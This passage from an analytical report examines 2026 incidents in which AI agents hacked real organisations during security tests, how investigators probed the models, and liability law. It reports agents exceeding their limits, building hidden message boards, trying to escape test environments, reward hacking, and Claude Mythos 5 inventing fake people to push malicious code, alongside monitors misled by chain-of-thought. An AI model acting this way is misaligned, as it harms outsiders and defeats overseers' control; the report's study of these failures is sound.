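That question covered only one of the five causes in the table, the one that shifts some blame to ExploitGym's makers. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective and how well OpenAI had investigated. The investigators also relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI for evidence about the causes that most implicate the company. That evidence is still useful, because companies have little reason to invent facts that make them look careless, but outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI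 left out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted worrying that a bad experience might stop companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this worry had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

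They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

Critics were especially unhappy that the investigators had no permission to examine events between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. Platformer quoted the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up copies of themselves that kept running. That possibility is a reason to investigate, but Patel's argument isn't evidence that it happened. OpenAI reported that it had removed the agents' known footholds and begun rebuilding the cluster.

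Some critics argued online that an investigation isn't independent if the company can edit the report. They wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after an air crash, and some thought the law should require such an investigation after a serious incident. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return when the first batch of records proved incomplete, and that the result was much better than OpenAI's account alone. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". But METR also wants more, and has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

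The disagreement about motive is good evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. But OpenAI risked fairly little by conceding the point about the agents' motive. A finding about why the test continued after 27 June could have been much more damaging, because one state attorney general had already subpoenaed the company and others had asked it to preserve documents.

When the NTSB investigates air crashes, it also works with manufacturers' engineers, but it can demand records and decides for itself what to publish. The messages that OpenAI staff exchanged after the alert on 27 June would be the equivalent of Boeing's record of the ten-second simulator test, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine them.

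### Accepting blame or spreading it?

One can read OpenAI's August documents as an acceptance of blame. OpenAI revealed that it had rewarded cheating, left the tests unmonitored and let one continue after an alert. It also traced the behaviour partly to training, an explanation that could cast doubt on other models trained the same way. Amazon and xAI, by contrast, had defended their models by blaming permissions and instructions. OpenAI also paused some of its training and said the pause caused significant costs and delays.

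OpenAI also spread responsibility in the same documents. It wrote that reward hacking was present "in all current frontier LLMs" and that the lessons applied to the whole industry. In the blog post, it warned that many other models would "soon reach comparable capabilities". After Deepwater Horizon, BP's rivals wanted people to think the problem was confined to BP. OpenAI has the opposite interest, because if every developer faces the same danger, OpenAI may seem just unlucky to have faced it first.

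This is partly true. Axios reported that, within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But other companies did not receive OpenAI's alert on 27 June, and a shared danger is a reason to take more care with such tests.

"Unprecedented" was a reasonable description of the attack, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also called "possibly the first of its kind". Calling it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is much harder to defend. OpenAI listed three contributing factors: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. More than a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and when they lost their message board, they built a new one within days. OpenAI had itself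 predicted on 21 July that attacks by AI agents would become "more commonplace", which people don't usually expect of a freak event.

The shift in explanations from July to August looks a little like the staged concessions that Hood and colleagues found among politicians, but OpenAI never denied the attack and disclosed its role within a day of making the connection. Reviewing millions of training records takes time, so the late emergence of the training causes is not suspicious. But OpenAI's staff had dealt with the alert of 27 June when it happened, and neither July statement mentioned it. The people who wrote the statements may not have known about it.

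The August documents look more like an acceptance of blame than an attempt to escape it. But OpenAI accepted blame as an organisation, without explaining who had known what. As for why its staff had not responded sooner, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its processes.

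## Can investigators establish why a model misbehaved?

The outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack had only days to work out the agents' motives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent weeks or months on similar incidents from 2026. They established fairly well what would have made the models stop, but learned much less about what the models had believed. Neither could fully explain why Claude Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the other models.

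### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic began its investigation two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have access.

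Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security firm's leaked credentials | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
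| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had believed what Anthropic told them, "arguably reasonably", and so mistook real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real.

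Anthropic did not use this explanation to blame Irregular. It promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have. But the explanation did protect the models, because a company can fix a faulty connection without retraining them.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had added two alignment problems to the operational failure. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July interpretation altogether. It attributed the models' conduct to *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic admitted that in July it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

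### Reading what the model wrote

The July account rested mainly on the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Early on, it reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the actual year.

To check whether the evidence had really been so unclear, Anthropic showed the result of each of Mythos 5's actions, without the rest of the record, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

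This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but failed to do so during its task. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the fresh copies had a direct question to answer and had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement, which Anthropic had blamed in July, may therefore explain some of the gap.

Models also leave things out of their chains of thought, and what they do write can mislead. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that searches records after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought, and about half when it could not. The model's talk of a simulation had persuaded the monitor, much as it had persuaded Anthropic's staff in July.

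### Asking the model

Investigators can also stop the record at a chosen point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. At the point where it published the software, it almost never acknowledged this. The rate later rose again to about 40 per cent, immediately after the model condensed its notes to free up memory. If a summary of the same events can change the answers that much, they are poor evidence of a stable belief.

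The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when investigators called the question a private note that operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some risk and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

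In 75 per cent of answers, Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission for its attack. When asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none. The second question was leading, however. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning, or what it means for a model to believe something.

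### Running it again with different evidence

In *resampling*, investigators choose a moment in the record, change the evidence given to the model, run it many times from that point and count how often it still takes the harmful action. This method does not depend on the model's own explanation of its behavior.

These experiments were the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real made it write that its target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

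The July account was partly right, though. When investigators inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although it looked for a simulated one in 22 per cent of runs. Knowing that a target is real is different from thinking it might be, but Anthropic was still troubled that only certainty had made a difference.

The models also tended to continue what they were already doing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

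Resampling also weakened the most reassuring evidence in the July report, that the internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so Anthropic had probably mistaken luck for good judgement. The same model readily gave up when Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without a penalty. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software had prevented it.

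Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation, because the model already thought its target was real. It acted against the company in 69 per cent of unaltered runs and in 67 per cent when investigators added proof that the company was genuine. Its behaviour depended instead on whether it had permission. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and what remained was mostly harmless browsing. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

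The method has two limitations. Each run starts with the original model's earlier misconduct already in the record, so a model may misbehave because it is continuing that pattern. Another AI also has to make up the outside systems' replies, which may be unconvincing.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns that activity into a paragraph of plain English, and a "template lens", which measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

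Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them (19 per cent) the autoencoder's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The template lens detected traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in passages calling the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text. Both results hint at doubts that the model did not write down.

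Anthropic rightly called this evidence weak. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions, such as "building a justification for continuing", sound like proof of bad faith but may only be accurate summaries of arguments for continuing in the text.

### Rebuilding the situation

For a *simulated replication*, Anthropic built new tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and used an AI to simulate the internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Mythos 5 also tried to get out of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs in separate tests based on ordinary software work, so the problem was not confined to hacking exercises. Mythos 5.1 did not try to get out in any of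 those runs.

The percentages do not predict how often a model would misbehave at work, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct. A more serious problem with the replications is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that the systems or the people were fake, and this time it was correct.

### Searching the training

Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. It found mild forms in about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's practice attempts. Typically the model argued that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because nobody would check. In about 0.025 per cent, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that a website was only a mock-up. Many of these cases came from faulty tasks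 that had no proper solution. If training had been rewarding either habit, one would expect that habit to grow more common as training went on, but neither did.

The best clue was that Anthropic had left out training that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure on impossible tasks. It had trained one version with some of these tasks and another without them, which was also penalised for asking users unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse in alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it.

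Later, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of the model and gave it a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct. This is an organisational cause, like the cable car company's decision to put off servicing the brake. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered it.

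Biased reasoning alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of the simulated hacking runs. Several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, yet Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in only 21 per cent of runs. Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause.

### The British test

AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

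In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI acknowledged in August that "to some degree, our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour." It had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the usual safeguards. It had not monitored the runs as they happened or told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to think the exercise had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

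Anthropic's first response also drew attention to the test. The company cited a "need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The point was fair, and it suited Anthropic, which had built the model.

The British incident also weakened part of Anthropic's July explanation. AISI had not told Mythos 5 that it lacked internet access, yet the model again treated real people as characters in an exercise. The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's prompt may have encouraged this mistake, but Mythos 5 could make it without that statement.

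AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October, after sharing and discussing their findings. Anthropic now called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports. AISI shifted its focus from its own test design to the model.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the notes Mythos 5 had written for itself just before submitting the malicious code. The researchers inserted as many as 16 clarifications into the notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person or had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

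With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack or prepared to in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions is the best-supported finding in either October report, because both came from the same notes. The cause of the gap is less clear. The notes still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 may have kept following its own plan, as in Anthropic's experiments. The explicit ban worked in 22 of 25 runs, but no one would accept that failure rate from an employee.

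Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", which is roughly what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was fake, although plenty of human programmers use one. In 12 per cent it cited the year 2026. All 15 arguments favoured the same conclusion, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them.

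That is persuasive, but the maintainer was a real person, so the researchers were always more likely to notice bad arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one.

### Better training, or better at spotting tests?

AISI also wrote 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and ran each model through them two to five times. The table compares the results with Anthropic's September replication.

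| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved the worst. Anthropic's tests before the release had rated the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, so they had missed a large difference.

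For Mythos 5.1, however, the two rates differ by a factor of about 100. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Anthropic counted acts such as creating a fake identity, while AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. In AISI's runs, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity 27 per cent of the time but reached the last stage only 8 per cent of the time. A company trying to reassure its customers and a critic trying to alarm them could each cite an accurate figure for Mythos 5.1.

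XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that the newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but explained it differently. In September Anthropic had credited training, including repairs to faulty practice tasks and more exercises in accepting failure. AISI warned that the newer models might simply be better at noticing when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

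Two kinds of suspicion are easy to confuse but can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. A model may attack if it thinks its target is fake, because nobody would get hurt, but behave well if it thinks researchers are checking its morals, because they are watching. A newer model could score better because it has better values, because it is less quick to call things fake, or because it has recognised the test.

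Some direct evidence supports the training explanation. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at the point in the real record where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Mythos 5. A real record gives a model less reason to suspect a staged test. But this experiment covered only one step, and Opus 5 almost never declined when placed at a similar point in the internal research model's record. The half-trained copy that received extra exercises also reasoned better, though the exercises might have taught it to recognise tests as well.

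Better training probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could look only at runs in which the model never mentioned being tested, but a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement over these incidents comes from treating three questions as one.

| Question | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
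|---|---|---|
| What made the act possible? | An accidental internet connection, with safeguards off | Deliberate internet access, with safeguards off |
| What moved the model to do it? | Persistence and biased reasoning, or, for Opus 4.7, an assumption that it had permission | Persistence and biased reasoning, sometimes in a task that seemed impossible |
| Who should have prevented it? | Anthropic as developer and tester, and Irregular | AISI as tester, and Anthropic as developer |

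In July Anthropic found that a faulty connection had made the attacks possible, and offered this as the reason the models had attacked. The connection was a but-for cause, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened without it. But an open connection doesn't explain why a model would use it to attack a stranger. The internal research model and Mythos 5 had similar abilities and the same kind of access, yet only one of them spent a long time checking whether the internet was real.

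A flaw in the model does not excuse the tester. People don't need to understand Mythos 5 to know that somebody should have checked the connection or watched what the agents were doing with it. AISI did not use the flaw as an excuse. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, before resuming most of its work, introduced the tighter internet controls and live monitoring described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It took these steps before publishing its study of the model's reasoning.

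### Compared with an air crash

Investigators can put an AI model back in almost the same situation hundreds of times, changing one fact at a time, to learn whether an act was typical or a fluke. Investigators of the Lion Air crash could not learn this about the pilots, because the pilots had died and a single crash doesn't show whether they would have done the same thing again.

But a model may behave differently in a re-run than it did in the original incident, and investigators may not be able to tell. A simulated internet may leave out something important, as Boeing's simulator tests did. Unlike a pilot's reflexes, a model's behaviour may also change because it has detected the simulation. In 89 per cent of AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated. AISI therefore left the model out of the main analysis of the July incident.

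The NTSB can demand a manufacturer's records, but in these cases the developer held the model, the tools for looking inside it and its training history. AISI had records of its own test and could read the models' full chains of thought, but it knew little about how Anthropic had trained them. So Järviniemi and colleagues could only suggest that training had favoured whatever reasoning got a task finished.

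Anthropic was fairly open by industry standards. It published the record of Mythos 5's attack and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR could interview employees and read records from outside the period of the incidents. AISI was also sharing its records with METR.

All of this access depended on Anthropic's consent. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did include the model in its October study, which came out at least six weeks after the release.

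## Can the law stop a company from blaming the AI or the user?

Anthropic chose which outsiders could examine Mythos 5 after its attacks, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. A legislature can also forbid some excuses. California has barred companies from arguing that an AI caused harm by itself, and a new European Union law will soon make it easier for injured people to prove that a product was defective. Both laws still let a company blame other people.

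### What a claimant has to prove

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a claimant in an American negligence case generally has to prove that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, that the injury would not have happened without the breach, that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected, and that there was damage. In a claim over a defective product, the claimant usually has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. In both kinds of case, the claimant has to show that each element is more likely than not to be true.

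To prove carelessness, the claimant has to name a precaution that the company should have taken. If nobody knows how to train a model that never cheats, the company can reply that this precaution wasn't available. The claimant will have a stronger case if they name an ordinary precaution that the company failed to take, such as checking an internet connection.

Defects are harder to prove because many American courts want evidence of a reasonable alternative design. For a model, that may mean showing that different training would have made it safer. Anthropic got evidence of this kind by giving a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 extra exercises, an experiment an outsider could not have run.

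A claimant can lose on causation even with excellent evidence. Suppose a model with a training flaw deletes a customer's files in 30 out of 100 identical runs, and a repaired version does so in 20. The flaw raised the risk by half, but about 20 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so the chance that the flaw was a but-for cause of any particular deletion is only a third. A customer who blamed the flaw would lose, but might win by blaming the company's decision to let the model delete files without asking, since no files would have been deleted without that decision.

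Damage is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to prove, but a firm may not know what an AI agent copied from its servers, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

### The defence that California removed

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

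California's legislature acted before the defence was known to have worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using it successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim but worried that judges might read it as banning any evidence about an AI, even evidence that someone else was at fault.

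Senators amended the bill that September to address this objection, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The final text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

| A company's argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
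| The agent chose to do this by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| The harm would have happened without our AI | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The user gave it a reckless instruction | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault |

The first and third arguments rely on nearly the same facts. A developer that cannot tell a jury "the agent acted alone" can still call an expert to testify that the agent's behaviour was too strange for any careful company to expect. Judges will have to decide when a claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable is really a claim that the agent acted alone. The foreseeability defence does have limits. Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, and each published incident makes it harder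 for a company to claim it didn't know of the risk.

The section applies to users as well as companies. If an AI agent deletes a neighbour's files, the person who gave it the task cannot argue in court that the agent decided by itself. That person can still blame the developer, and the developer can blame them. The law rules out blaming the AI but does not specify who should take its share of the blame. Mock jurors sometimes shifted that share to users and victims.

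Supporters of the bill disagreed about how much it would do. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which also backed the bill, told senators that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. Mondaq's legal commentary *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". That seems right, because the ban removes an excuse without supplying any of the evidence a claimant needs.

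### When the developer and the deployer blame each other

In 2026 Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law on automated systems that influence important decisions about people. Nguyen and colleagues report that when someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination law, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

Suppose a landlord uses a screening system that scores one ethnic group unfairly, and rejects tenants based on those scores. The landlord can blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the settings the landlord chose. Each then has a reason to produce evidence against the other, as BP and its contractors did after Deepwater Horizon. But the rule covers only discrimination, so it would not apply if an AI agent deleted a company's files or hacked a stranger.

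Companies can also avoid a public argument by agreeing in advance who will pay if the system fails. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the developer and the deployer are usually both corporations and can settle this by contract. An ordinary user has little chance to negotiate the terms of service.

### The first lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It is not asking for damages, according to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026).

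LASST's case combines two laws. California's computer crime law forbids "knowingly" entering a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. The Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

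"Knowingly" may be the hardest part of the case to prove. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but section 1714.46 does not make an agent's knowledge the company's knowledge. LASST therefore also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The alert of 27 June helps LASST because it meant some staff knew that agents were using an unapproved message board, but it does not show that anyone expected the agents to attack Hugging Face.

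LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It says it did because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

Hugging Face would have been a more obvious claimant, but it is not part of the case, so LASST has had to rely heavily on what OpenAI and the outside investigators published.

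OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The state's own case, filed on 16 November, relies less on what the agents did. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known weaknesses. On this theory, OpenAI made the harmful choices, so it hardly matters whether the agents acted autonomously.

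Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it ran its tests. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order a company to remove. California counties used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

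Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of these episodes came before July, they would badly weaken any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, but the number alone does not show when they happened or how serious they were.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

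OpenAI has a point about fairness, because other developers have had similar incidents and the state sued only OpenAI. But those incidents do not excuse OpenAI, just as a driver cannot escape a speeding fine because others were speeding. The argument may even hurt OpenAI in court, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every laboratory recognises it. OpenAI could answer that the other laboratories recognised it only after July.

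Other companies are being sued too. In another complaint from November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems they cannot control. In one of the incidents the nonprofits describe, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers.

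Both cases over the Hugging Face attack are at an early stage, and neither appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Even without a final judgment, the cases could bring out more than OpenAI has published. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. In a lawsuit he can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over more, such as what staff wrote to one another after the June alert. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says it learned from an alert on its own systems. The internal messages should show which account is right.

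### Europe's help for injured people

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. It counts software, including AI, as a product, which the 1985 version had left uncertain. Member states have to write the directive into their national laws, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

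The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. In certain situations the court must also presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, unless the company proves otherwise.

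An invented case shows the difference. Marta pays for an AI agent that controls her heating, and asks it to lower her bills. While she is away in January, the boiler switches off for three days. The pipes freeze and burst, causing €20,000 of damage. The developer says the boiler must have failed.

Without the new rules, Marta has to prove that the agent turned off the boiler and that a properly made agent would not have done so. The developer holds the agent's records, and her expert cannot examine the model. If the judge thinks a faulty agent and a faulty boiler are equally likely causes, Marta loses.

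With the new rules, the case could go differently:

1. Marta shows that the boiler recorded a remote command just before it stopped. This makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose the agent's records.
2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Burst pipes are typical of a controller that turns off the heating in a frost, so the court can presume the causal link too.
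3. If the developer hands over the records but nobody can explain why the agent sent the command, Marta may argue that the technology is too complex for her to prove a defect. She then has to show only that a defect is likely, for example because other customers' agents did the same thing.
4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. It might show that an engineer sent the command by hand while repairing the boiler.

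The third step matters most for misalignment because it lets a claimant win without knowing why the model misbehaved. The developer has to rebut the presumption, so an unexplained cause would hurt the developer more than the victim.

The directive also limits how far a developer can shift blame. If a defect and a third party's mistake together caused the damage, the developer still owes the victim the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was also careless, so the developer could still blame Marta if she had ignored three warnings about the boiler.

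A company can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. Developers of misaligned models will probably try it, but they may find it hard to use once researchers have published ways to detect the behaviour in question.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for damage to property they use only for work. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, including those brought by businesses, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

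### Does the EU AI Act cover a test that escapes?

A manufacturer is also not liable under the directive for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. That seems to exclude the research prototype that made up most of OpenAI's attackers.

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, has a similar gap. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests behind the recent attacks.

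The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Agents that break into a real company are acting in the real world, but an accidental escape fits this definition badly because OpenAI intended the test to stay inside a closed environment.

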